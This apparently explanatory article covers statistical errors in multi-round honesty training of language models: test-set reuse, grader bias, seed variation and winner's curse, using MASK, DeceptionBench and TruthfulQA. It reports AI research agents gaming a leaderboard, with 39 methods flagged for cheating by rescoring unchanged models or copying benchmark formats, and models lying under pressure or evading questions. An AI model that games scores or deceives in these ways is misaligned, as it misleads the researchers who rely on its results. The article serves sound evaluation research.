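# Test-set reuse and statistical errors in multi-round honesty training of language models

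## What a multi-round honesty experiment measures

Honesty training is extra training meant to make a language model state fewer falsehoods. It usually takes place in rounds. In each round, researchers train the model, score it on a fixed set of test questions and use the score to decide what to change before training again. At the end, they typically report a fall in the lie rate, the share of test questions on which a grader marks the model's answer as dishonest.

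In this loop, researchers use the same questions to decide what to try next and to measure how well it worked. A fall in the measured rate of lying from 30% to 24% over ten rounds may therefore mean that the model lies less. It may also come from chance, from picking the best of several noisy results, or from changes that help only on those questions.

### One project from start to finish

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) documents such a loop in unusual detail. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 acted as the researchers and tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, one at a time.

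The deception experiment started with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with plenty of room to improve. Five agents worked on it in parallel. In each round, an agent read what the others had tried, proposed a training method, built the training data and trained Gemma for about half an hour on one processor. A monitor rejected any code that used benchmark questions or text from a stronger model.

A separate program then scored the trained model on three subsets of MASK, an honesty benchmark described below. For each subset $b$ it computed the fraction of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

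$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

If the untrained model is honest on 70% of questions and the trained one on 79%, the method has closed 9 of the 30 points between the baseline and full honesty, a fraction of 0.3. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across subsets, which drops to zero if any subset fails to improve. The baseline is itself a measured score, so if it is low by chance, every method compared with it looks better than it is. The program also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

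Each result went onto a shared leaderboard, which the agents could see when they chose their next proposals. This continued for up to 48 hours or until scores stopped rising, by which time the leaderboard held roughly 150 methods. For the final tests, Chen and colleagues ran the leading methods on a different benchmark, DeceptionBench, and picked the one that did best. They then tested that method with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents new scenarios and questions another over several turns.

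In other projects, the team can adjust the reward. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and about 65,000 example conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive reply. A lie detector that read the model's internal activations helped to label them. A truthful reply earned a reward of 1, a lie the detector caught earned −1, and a lie it missed earned 2. After training, GPT-4o graded the model's replies on held-out data, for at least two seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices). Deception rates ranged from under 25% to over 85%, depending on the training algorithm, the detector's accuracy and the penalty for drifting away from a reference model. A team working in rounds could change any of these after seeing a score.

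A multi-round experiment can use a continuing design or a restart design. In a continuing design, each round starts from the previous round's checkpoint (the saved copy of the model's weights). In a restart design, every round starts from the same model and only the recipe changes. The recipe is the data, objective and settings of a training run, but not its seed. Chen and colleagues used a restart design, in which agents passed on code, notes and scores between rounds but restarted Gemma from the same checkpoint each time.

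Restarting training each round makes the later statistics much easier, because a team can run the recipes from rounds 3 and 7 with several new seeds and compare them directly. If each round instead continues from the previous checkpoint, repeating round 7 properly means repeating the six rounds before it. The amount of training also grows with every round, so an improvement at round 7 may come more from the extra training than from the team's changes. If the team kept the round 3 checkpoint because of a lucky score, every later round builds on those weights. Even with restarts, a lucky score can influence the team's choice of recipe.

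### False statements and lies

A model that says something false because it has the fact wrong has made an error, which more knowledge would correct. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's own belief and that the speaker intends the listener to accept. For example, the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. If a model affirms that the rate was above 5% when asked neutrally but denies it in a press statement, it has lied, whereas a model that denies it both times is wrong about the fact.

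Researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs, so Ren and colleagues use a working definition in which a belief is what the model answers consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it towards a false answer. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, do not require intent to deceive and count any statement the model believes to be false as a lie. As one piece of evidence that they were observing lies, they report that training on unrelated honesty data raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. That training supplied no answers to the test questions, so new knowledge cannot explain the gain. Cundy and Gleave use a narrower test and call a reply deceptive only if the preceding conversation directly contradicts it. These three definitions can produce three different lie rates from the same answers, so a project that changes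 definition between rounds cannot compare its lie rates across those rounds.

A further objection is that some of this behaviour is just acting. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that MASK and DeceptionBench blur deception with role-play and plain instruction-following, since many prompts assign the model a part. Ren and colleagues partly answer this objection. They took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether its previous statement had been true, and its replies agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases. This supports the labels, but it does not settle whether a model playing a dishonest spokesman is lying in the sense people worry about. The practical risk for honesty training is that a model's lie rate drops because it learns to refuse the part.

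### How three benchmarks turn answers into a score

Each MASK item has a pressure prompt, which a person wrote to make a false statement tempting, and usually some neutral questions about the same fact. The model answers the pressure prompt once. It answers the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no facts, two indirect questions. A grading model identifies which version of the fact each answer states or implies, and a program compares them. The item counts as a lie if the statement under pressure contradicts a consistent belief. The honesty score is one minus the share of lies. Ren and colleagues released 1,000 items publicly and hold back another 500 to check for overfitting. The automated labels agreed with hand labels on 86.4% of a 150-item check.

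A model can have a low lie rate on MASK without often being honest, because evasive answers and items on which the model has no stable belief do not count as lies. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, lied on 13.1% of items, while the far more capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6%. But Llama was openly honest on only 13.9% of items, compared with 47.6% for Claude. On the remaining 73%, Llama evaded the question or had no stable belief to contradict. A round of training that teaches a model to evade questions, or makes its beliefs less stable, will therefore also lower the lie rate. Reports of a fall in lies on MASK should include the share of openly honest answers.

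*DeceptionBench* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has 150 scenarios covering economy, healthcare, education, social interaction and entertainment. Each comes in ten variants: two plain, four with a reward or a threat, and four in which a second model keeps pressing over several turns. GPT-4o compares the model's reasoning and its final response with the scenario's stated truth and labels each honest or deceptive. The deception rate is the number of deceptive labels divided by the number of valid outputs. GPT-4o's labels matched the human annotators' majority label in 97.1% of 420 checked interactions. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave deceptive responses in 31% of the plain cases and 87% of the multi-turn cases with threats, so a DeceptionBench score is hard to interpret without knowing which variant was used.

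Some of the questions are also broken. Gupta and colleagues found that in 27 of the 150 scenarios (18%) at least one variant leaves out the fact that the model is supposed to be lying about. In one, a client asks for help presenting a certificate for a $50,000 donation. The grader has been told that the donation never happened, and the model has not. High agreement between graders is no help here, because people and GPT-4o can agree perfectly while working from information that the model never had. (A different benchmark with the same name, from *Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (2025), has 180 scenarios, and its scores are not comparable.)

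TruthfulQA is older and measures false statements rather than lies. Its 817 original questions invite common misconceptions. In the older multiple-choice format, the model picked the one correct answer from several options. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on this format without using the question. In *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the benchmark's creators replaced it with a choice between one true and one false answer. Nearly all the models they tested did better on the new format, which suggests that those models had not been exploiting the old format's weakness. The score on the new format is the share of correct picks, and guessing gives 50%.

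The new version has 790 pairs, but it also has a weakness, because surface features of the answers help reveal which are true. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six such features, including length, hedging and the number of negations. Without access to the questions, it distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with only 6% of the false ones. Training that only makes a model more likely to choose answers beginning with "No" could therefore look like progress. Namjoo and colleagues have released a cleaned subset of 476 pairs, TruthfulQA-476, on which the same classifier does barely better than chance.

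### Which questions influence which decisions

The training set is the material used to update the model's weights. A selection set contains test questions whose scores influence any decision during the project. A sealed set contains questions that no decision has depended on and that the team scores only for the final report. The common term "held-out" can refer to either a selection set or a sealed set, because it means only that the questions stayed out of the training data, whether or not anyone acted on the scores.

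In the deception project, the MASK subsets were a selection set. The agents never saw DeceptionBench, so the score Chen and colleagues report on it for the leaderboard's top method comes from sealed questions. But they also used DeceptionBench to choose which method went on to the final tests, and they say it became a validation set for that choice. Its score for the chosen method is therefore a selected score. They did not use Petri to choose anything, so it stayed sealed.

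Test results can reach later rounds without anyone reading a test question. The main routes are these:

- Choice of checkpoint. A team scores several saved copies from one run and continues with the one that lied least.
- Choice of data. The model lies most on prompts about company statistics, so the next round gets more training examples of that kind. At the far end of this route, 10 of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues flagged as cheating had training data that copied a benchmark's format.
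- Reward changes. The team raises the penalty for a detected lie after a poor score and keeps the new value if the score improves.
- Prompt edits. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, prompts asking for honesty raised the average honesty rate from 52% to 65% on top of training. A team that tries thirty such prompts on one set of questions and keeps the winner has selected on those questions.
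- The decision to stop. A project that ends after a good round and carries on after a bad one will tend to finish on a lucky score.

These also include scoring an unchanged model again, which accounted for 26 of the 39 flagged methods. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

Every benchmark score carries some information about the test questions, and an agent that chooses its next method from a leaderboard uses that information. Repeated choices of this kind can gradually fit the agent's methods to one test set, which is called adaptive overfitting. Chen and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they argue that their agents could not overfit a benchmark because they never saw its test examples. They do concede that the best of about 150 noisy scores is biased upwards, a related problem that statisticians call the winner's curse.

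### The true rate, the measured rate and a running example

The true rate, $p$, is the share of lies the model would tell across all questions of the kind that the benchmark samples. Nobody observes it. The measured rate is the number of lies on the test divided by the number of questions, $n$. If the questions are independent draws and the model answers each once, every graded answer is a 0 or a 1 with variance $p(1-p)$. The average of $n$ such answers has a typical error, the standard error, of

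$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In practice researchers put the measured rate in place of $p$.

The calculations in the following sections use one invented example. A benchmark has 400 questions, and the starting model's lie rate is 30%. The model lies 10% of the time on 300 of the questions and 90% of the time on the other 100, which averages to 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%. The standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 400) = 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. With a fresh draw of 400 questions each time, about 95 measurements in 100 would fall between 25.5% and 34.5%, even if the model did not change.

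The uneven split does not affect this formula, which depends only on the overall rate, but it will affect others. The split is also realistic. Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted the items on which a model lied at least once. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 44.5% in a single run to 63.0% over ten. If every item had carried the same 44.5% risk, ten runs would have found a lie on more than 99% of them. The invented example would give about 74%, so if anything it understates how unevenly real models' lies are spread across items.

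Benchmarks in actual use differ a lot in size, and so in precision:

| Set of questions | Number | Standard error at a 30% rate |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, public items | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| TruthfulQA, two-answer version | 790 | 1.6 points |
| TruthfulQA-476 | 476 | 2.1 points |
| Running example | 400 | 2.3 points |
| Average benchmark in Chen and colleagues | about 200 | 3.2 points |
| DeceptionBench, one variant per scenario | 150 | 3.7 points |
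| Smallest benchmark Chen and colleagues would admit | 25 | 9.2 points |

Using all six single-turn variants of DeceptionBench gives 900 answers, but six versions of the same story, such as one about a tax return, are not independent questions. Putting 900 into the formula therefore underestimates the standard error. The formula also leaves out the variation between training runs that differ only in their seed, and systematic grader errors, which do not shrink as questions are added.

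## How far an honesty score moves by chance

The standard error of 2.3 points in the running example covers chance in both which 400 questions were chosen for the test and which answer the model gave to each. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can lie on a question in one run and answer it truthfully in the next. Grader mistakes and differences between training runs add further error, and either can be larger than the standard error.

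The sources of chance variation need different remedies. An unlucky draw of questions still skews the score when every question is asked ten times, and a lucky training run can still raise it on a test with a million questions.

### Questions and answers

In the running example, one graded answer to a randomly chosen question has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If $p_i$ is the chance of a lie on question $i$, the variance splits like this:

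$$p(1-p) = \text{Var}(p_i) + \text{Mean}\left[p_i(1-p_i)\right]$$

$\text{Var}(p_i)$ measures how much the risk differs between questions. In the example, 300 questions carry a 10% risk and 100 carry a 90% risk, so it is 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.12. The remaining 0.09 is the variance between answers to the same question, which is 0.1 × 0.9 for both types of question. Dividing each part by 400 and taking the square root gives 1.7 points of error from the questions and 1.5 points from the answers.

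Scoring the same checkpoint again on the same questions resamples only the answers, so the repeated scores will scatter by about 1.5 points around a value that may itself be off by 1.7 points or more. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises benchmark builders who run a test several times and report the spread as their error bar, because that spread leaves out the error from the choice of questions. Wang allows an exception where people care only about the specific questions, as with a driving test whose questions are public. The exception doesn't apply to honesty benchmarks, because they are meant to measure how honest a model is on new questions.

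Averaging $K$ answers per question shrinks only the answer part:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.12 + 0.09/K}{400}}$$

Ten answers per question bring the standard error from 2.3 down to 1.8 points, and no number of answers brings it below 1.7.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing variance by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. In the running example, a model that always gave its likelier answer would lie on exactly the 100 tempting questions, so its rate would be 25% instead of the original 30%. The variation within questions would vanish, but the variation between them would grow from 0.12 to 0.19, so the standard error would only drop to 2.2 points. The team would have changed what it was measuring and gained almost no precision. Wang found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a coding benchmark. Most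 of the noise in comparisons between models came from the answers at temperature 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

A multi-round project mostly needs to know whether the lie rate changed. For each question, let $d_i$ be the new model's graded answer minus the old model's, so that it is −1, 0 or 1. The paired difference is the average $\bar d$ of these values, and its standard error is

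$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}{n-1}}$$

If the "new" model is really the old one scored a second time, the two scorings have a 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% chance of disagreeing on any question in the running example. About 72 of the 400 answers will flip, roughly half in each direction. The variance of $d_i$ is therefore 0.18, and the standard error is √(0.18/400), or 2.1 points. About one such comparison in twenty will show a change of more than 4 points.

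A team that treated the two scores as independent would get a standard error of √((0.21 + 0.21)/400), or 3.2 points. Pairing gives a smaller standard error because a question that draws a dishonest answer from one model usually draws one from the other, and subtracting question by question removes this shared variation.

Now suppose that training works, lowering the risk of a lie from 90% to 10% on 30 of the 100 tempting questions and changing nothing else. The true lie rate falls from 30% to 24%. Because the improvement is concentrated in a few questions, its measured size also depends on which questions the test happened to include, and this adds 0.044 to the variance of $d_i$. The paired standard error becomes 2.4 points, compared with 3.1 without pairing. The 6-point fall is therefore 2.5 standard errors in the paired analysis and 1.9 in the unpaired one, just short of the conventional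 threshold of 1.96.

Extra answers per question reduce the standard error far more in a paired comparison than they did for a single score. With ten answers per question from each model, the paired standard error halves to about 1.2 points.

These invented numbers resemble real ones. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of the paired difference was usually close to $p(1-p)$, the variance for one model. In the running example, the paired variance is 0.18 or 0.22, and $p(1-p)$ is 0.21. As a rule of thumb, then, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang puts the standard error of a typical comparison at 6 points unpaired, 4 points paired, and 1 to 2 points when the researcher also averages over many answers. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness,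 however, so the same pattern may not hold for lies.

Scoring an unchanged model twice is also a good check on the whole measuring procedure. Kaplan (2026) did this for 40 model versions in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Each version twice answered 180 prompts about whether it would take more resources or access than its task needed. The two scores typically differed by about 3 points. Kaplan's 95% intervals wrongly indicated a change in 2 of the 40 cases, which matches the 5% error rate expected of such intervals. A project could run this check before its first round with one extra scoring.

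The check covers only what varies between the two scorings. Kaplan also found that the unmodified model's score moved by up to about 3 points between server instances, and therefore advises against treating gaps of that size as real when the two models ran on different servers. Test settings can change the score much more. One of Kaplan's fine-tuned models scored 1 point below its reference when it could reason before answering, and 30 points below when it could not. If a team changes such a setting between rounds, the new scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

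### Variants of one question

Kaplan's 180 prompts were 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. A model that answers one paraphrase badly will probably answer the others badly too, so the six answers carry much less information than answers to six separate questions would. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. The six single-turn variants of each DeceptionBench scenario also form a cluster, as do repeated answers to the same question.

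Miller's standard error for clustered data adds a term for answers that move together:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} g_i\, g_j}$$

Here $g_i$ is the gap between graded answer $i$ and the average over all $n$ answers, and the sum covers every pair of answers from the same cluster. The product of two gaps is positive when two variants of one scenario fall on the same side of the average. If the variants were unrelated, the products would cancel out, leaving the ordinary standard error.

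Suppose a test has 150 scenarios with six variants each, and the risk of a lie varies between scenarios as in the running example but is the same for all six variants of a scenario. The ordinary formula treats the 900 answers as independent and gives a standard error of 1.5 points. The correct figure is √((0.12 + 0.09/6)/150), or 3.0 points. With one variant per scenario it would be 3.7 points, so six times as many answers reduce the error only modestly. Real variants are less alike than this, and the standard error for DeceptionBench is probably between 1.5 and 3.0 points. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, cites Miller for clustered standard errors more than three times as large as the naive ones.

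An alternative is to fit a statistical model with one number for how strongly the variants in a cluster resemble each other. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that if some clusters contain near-duplicates and others don't, one number is only a compromise, while Miller's formula still targets the right variance. Kaplan uses resampling instead of a formula. He draws 30 questions at random with replacement, keeps all six paraphrases of each, and recomputes the result, repeating this 10,000 times. The spread of the results gives the interval. To compare two models, the team should first compute the differences $d_i$ and then apply one of these methods to them, which adds the benefit of pairing.

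### What grader errors do to a lie rate

Kaplan's grading model labelled the same 600 replies twice and gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The grader's inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise across Kaplan's comparisons. Consistency checks cannot detect systematic errors, however, because a grader that overlooks a certain kind of lie will overlook it again the next time.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of honest answers that the grader wrongly marks as lies (false positives), and $\beta$ the share of real lies that it lets through (false negatives). If the true lie rate is $p$, the grader will on average report

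$$r = p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha$$

Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{r-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The formula requires the grader to do better than chance ($\alpha + \beta < 1$).

Suppose the grader in the running example has $\alpha$ = 5% and $\beta$ = 15%. At a true lie rate of 30% it reports 29%, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. At a true rate of 24% it reports 24.2%, so a real fall of 6 points appears as 4.8. In general, this grader shrinks every change by the factor $1-\alpha-\beta$, here 0.8. A model that never lied would still score 5%. The reported rate is too low when the true rate is above $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is 25% here, and too high when it is below. Successful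 honesty training can therefore move a model from the range where the grader understates its lie rate into the range where the grader overstates it.

A single agreement figure isn't enough to correct a measured lie rate for labeling errors. Ren and colleagues' automated labels for MASK agreed with hand labels 86.4% of the time, so about 14 labels in 100 were wrong if the hand labels were right. The measured lie rate would be about 14 points too low if those errors were all missed lies, but about right if they were evenly divided between missed lies and false alarms.

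On 200 medical questions with known good and bad answers, the grader in Kaplan's study raised no false alarms but caught only 77% of the harmful answers. Kaplan therefore warns that the reported rates of harmful advice are too low. The correction formula would raise the highest reported rate from 54% to about 70%.

To use the formula, a team has to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from answers that people have labelled by hand, which brings in error of its own. With $n_0$ hand-labelled honest answers and $n_1$ hand-labelled lies, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

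$$\text{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-p)^2\dfrac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n_0} + p^2\dfrac{\beta(1-\beta)}{n_1}}{(1-\alpha-\beta)^2}$$

With 100 hand labels of each kind, the correction removes a bias of 1 point in the running example but raises the standard error from 2.3 to 3.7 points, so the raw score is usually closer to the truth. The correction also doesn't provide better evidence of a change. It scales the measured fall of 4.8 points back up to 6, but it scales the standard error up by at least the same factor. If the grader's error rates have stayed the same, a raw paired comparison is enough to tell whether the model lies less, and the correction is needed only to estimate by how much.

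Hand labels also reproduce any flaw in the definition of a lie. In MASK, a lie is a statement under pressure that contradicts the model's answers to neutral questions. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that some prompts appear to change what a model believes, in which case the contradiction may be honest. Ren and colleagues tried to exclude such prompts by avoiding phrases like "new evidence suggests". If one remains and the model answers honestly, a person following the same rule would still label the answer a lie, so the calibration set would not reveal the mistake.

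### When training changes the style that the grader reacts to

Kaplan argues that a grader's blind spots and biases cancel when the same grader scores a model before and after a change. This is mostly right if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for both versions, although the shrinkage remains. But honesty training changes how a model writes. It may add hedges, caveats and phrases such as "to be transparent", which may affect the grader's scores.

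Suppose the trained model in the running example still lies on 30% of questions but hedges more, so the grader misses 30% of its lies, up from 15%. The reported lie rate drops 4.5 points, from 29% to 24.5%, which is almost the same as the 4.8-point drop that a real improvement of 6 points produced. If the team applies the correction with the error rates it measured on the old model, the corrected lie rate is 24.4% and the false improvement grows to 5.6 points. Only new hand labels for the trained model's answers would bring the estimate back to 30%. Pairing, averaging and adding questions reduce random error but don't remove this bias.

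*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with real models in which correcting a grader's scores made the error larger. It compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions that have an answer key. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate according to the key, but 12.7 points less accurate when Mistral Large graded the answers. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

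The grader was much worse at judging Gemma than Qwen, with $1-\alpha-\beta$ at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by this quantity, so it magnified the mismatch. Giving each model its own correction removed the false confidence but produced an interval from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, which bases its estimate on the hand-labelled answers and uses the grader's labels only to refine that estimate, got the direction right but overstated the gap at 14.9 points. Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases rather than looking for the estimator with the most pleasing answer.

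This was an extreme case, with two unrelated models and a grader close to guessing on one of them. Two rounds of the same model should be much more alike. But the raw comparison was still off by about 4 or 5 points, depending on the grader, on mathematics questions, where the grader did better and its error rates did not differ clearly between the models. A round of honesty training could easily produce an effect of that size. Teams should therefore label a sample of answers from each model they compare, and report $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each.

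### What a seed changes

So far we have treated the checkpoints as fixed. If a team runs the same recipe again with a new seed, it gets a different checkpoint, which may have a different true lie rate. Many projects train with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. With LoRA, the seed sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the training examples. In reinforcement learning, it also influences which answers the model generates during training, and so which ones earn a reward.

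The measured lie rate of one run can be written as

$$\text{score} = p + u + e$$

where $p$ is now the recipe's average lie rate over all possible seeds, $u$ is how far this particular run ended up from that average, and $e$ is the scoring error from questions and answers. Scoring the checkpoint again changes $e$ and leaves $u$ exactly as it was. After a thousand scorings on fresh questions, the team would know $p + u$ very precisely and would still have no idea whether $u$ was zero or 5 points.

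Chance variation in sampling an answer to one question does not affect the next, so it averages out over a long test. Wang notes that this independence does not hold for training seeds. All the answers come from the same weights, so a seed that leaves the model slightly more evasive can shift hundreds of answers in the same direction. Wang applied the ordinary paired test to pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. Significant differences appeared more often than expected by chance on the benchmark nq, and less often on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. An ordinary error bar may or may not cover seed variation, and a team can find out only by training again with a different seed.

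Researchers disagree about how much weight to give seed variation. Wang calls it an intuitive standard that does not correspond to the statistical one, while Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, treat it as the error bar that matters. The disagreement mostly goes away once the claim is specific. Showing that one checkpoint lies less than another requires enough questions and a reliable grader, while showing that a training recipe makes models lie less requires several runs. Multi-round projects usually need the claim about the recipe, because they use each result to decide what to train next.

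Suppose that in the running example $u$ has a standard deviation of 3 points, and a team compares two recipes with one run each. The standard error of the difference grows from 2.4 points to √(2.4² + 3² + 3²), or 4.9. A fall of 6 points is then 1.2 standard errors instead of 2.5. Unlimited test questions would only reduce the standard error to 4.2 points.

### Measured seed variation

Kirouane and Petrocheilos were fine-tuning open models to reason in Greek and had spent several weeks building new training sets to raise accuracy. Halfway through the project, they retrained one configuration of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, changing only the random seed. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. Every run used the same questions, and the model always gave its most likely answer, so neither the choice of questions nor random sampling could explain the gaps.

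The standard deviation across seeds was 4.4 points, and the range was 7.7. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate their benchmark's sampling error at ±3.4 points and conclude that training variation is roughly twice as large. They seem to compare the range with that margin, which are different measures of spread. If the 3.4 points are the usual 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds is about 2.5 times as large.

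The extra runs overturned five conclusions that the researchers had already written down. Only one effect on accuracy survived, a difference of 6.9 points between two ways of training. This difference is smaller than the 7.7-point range, but it is based on 15 separately trained models, whereas the other effects were based on single runs.

Three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation: it is 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The scores also look more like two normal runs and one failure than like even scatter. In the bad run, 41% of the answers lacked the final line the prompt asked for, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, and the score on logic questions fell by about 20 points. Other behaviour differed little between runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning ranged from 132 to 152 words.

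The same training recipe can give stable scores on one measure and erratic scores on another, and a team cannot assume that its lie rate is stable. For example, a run that turned out evasive by chance would get a lower lie rate on MASK.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, also found that some measures vary much more than others. They trained RoBERTa-large, an older and much smaller language model, with five seeds on each of 13 standard language tasks. The standard deviation, which they call a variance although their formula takes a square root, ranged from less than 0.1 points on one task to more than 12 on three others. Individual answers can also change when the score barely does. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation was only 0.24 points, yet two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions. On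 WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they differed on 21%.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied a skill closer to honesty by training Qwen2.5-7B to judge whether it could answer a question correctly. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher confidence score to a question it can answer than to one it can't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Over four independent runs of the first two training stages, AUROC averaged 0.777 with a standard deviation of 0.009. After a third stage, it averaged 0.811 with a standard deviation of 0.003 over three runs, but those runs all started from the same earlier checkpoint, so the smaller standard deviation leaves out any variation from the earlier stages.

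Kaplan retrained two versions of Qwen3.5-9B with a second seed. One version scored 1.2 points below its reference with the original seed and 2.3 points below with the new one. The other scored 12.1 and 12.4 points below. The scores changed little between seeds, but the experiment could easily have missed a seed effect of 2 or 3 points, because the 95% intervals extended about 2 to 3 points either way for the first version and about 4 points for the second.

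| Study | Model | Measure | Seeds | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Accuracy, reasoning in Greek | 3 | 4.4 points |
| Fu and colleagues, independent runs | Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC, judging what it can answer | 4 | 0.009 |
| Fu and colleagues, shared starting point | Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC, judging what it can answer | 3 | 0.003 |
| Kaplan | Qwen3.5-9B | Share of answers declining extra resources | 2 | 0.8 and 0.2 points, calculated from the paired runs |
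| Zhou and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | Accuracy on BoolQ | 5 | 0.2 points |
| Zhou and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | Accuracy on WiC | 5 | 2.8 points |
| Zhou and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | Accuracy on MultiRC | 5 | 12.2 points |
| Zhou and colleagues | RoBERTa-large | Accuracy on COPA | 5 | 12.8 points |

None of these studies measured a lie rate, and their spreads differ too much for a project to use a number from the table. The 3 points in the running example are plausible, but so are 0.5 and 10. A project has to measure seed variation on its own benchmark by repeating at least one recipe with different seeds.

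### How seed variation builds up over rounds

In a restart design, each round draws a new $u$ and the old one disappears. In a continuing design, each round inherits the luck of the rounds before it. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation that one round of training adds, and let $\varphi$ be the share of a round's luck that survives each later round. After $T$ rounds, the variance from seeds is

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \varphi^2 + \varphi^4 + \dots + \varphi^{2(T-1)}\right)$$

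If later training erases all the chance changes from earlier rounds, $\varphi$ is 0 and the standard deviation stays at $\sigma$. If half of each change survives each round, the standard deviation levels off at about 1.15$\sigma$. If all of it survives, the standard deviation grows to $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. When $\sigma$ is 3 points, that is 9.5 points after ten rounds, enough to create or hide a fall from 30% to 24%. The value of $\varphi$ probably depends on how strongly each round trains the same behaviour. A round that trains directly on lying may correct an earlier chance change, while a round aimed at something else may leave it in place.

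Scoring error does not build up from round to round, because the model samples new answers each time a team scores it. A lucky set of answers in round 3 has no effect on the score in round 4. Luck in a training run does carry over to later rounds, because its effects are stored in the weights.

When later rounds build on a lucky training run, a chance result can look well confirmed. Suppose round 3 scores 4 points lower, and so better, than its recipe would on average, and later training preserves the gain. The scores for rounds 4 to 10 will then all be lower than those for rounds 1 and 2. All seven reflect the same lucky run, but on a chart they look like further evidence that the change in round 3 worked. After an unlucky run, the team may drop a good idea and then spend several rounds repairing a problem that the idea never caused. If the team also uses scores to choose which checkpoint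 to continue from, it will tend to pick lucky ones, which adds bias to the random variation.

Fu and colleagues carried out three updates in a row and reported accuracy on 1,000 held-out questions after each: 65.9%, 64.4% and 66.1%. The fall and rise could be chance, because a single score of this kind has a standard error of 1.5 points, and by Wang's rule of thumb so does the difference between two of them. It is also impossible to tell from one sequence how much of the movement came from the seeds. Fu and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether accuracy builds up over the rounds, and say only that it stayed below the original model's 67.2%.

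Repeating only the final round with new seeds takes little compute, but it shows only the variation that this round adds. A team that repeats the whole sequence should use the recipes it settled on the first time. If it changes the recipes in response to new scores, the comparison will no longer show how much of the difference between the two sequences came from the seeds and how much from the method.

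## Why the best-scoring round disappoints on retesting

After several rounds, a team has a lie rate for each round's model and usually reports the lowest. If the team tests that model again, the lie rate will probably be higher, even though the model has not changed. Picking the lowest rate favours models that scored well partly by luck, and that luck does not carry over to the next test. The size of this effect, called the winner's curse, depends on how many candidates the team compared, how noisy the scores are and how much the candidates really differ.

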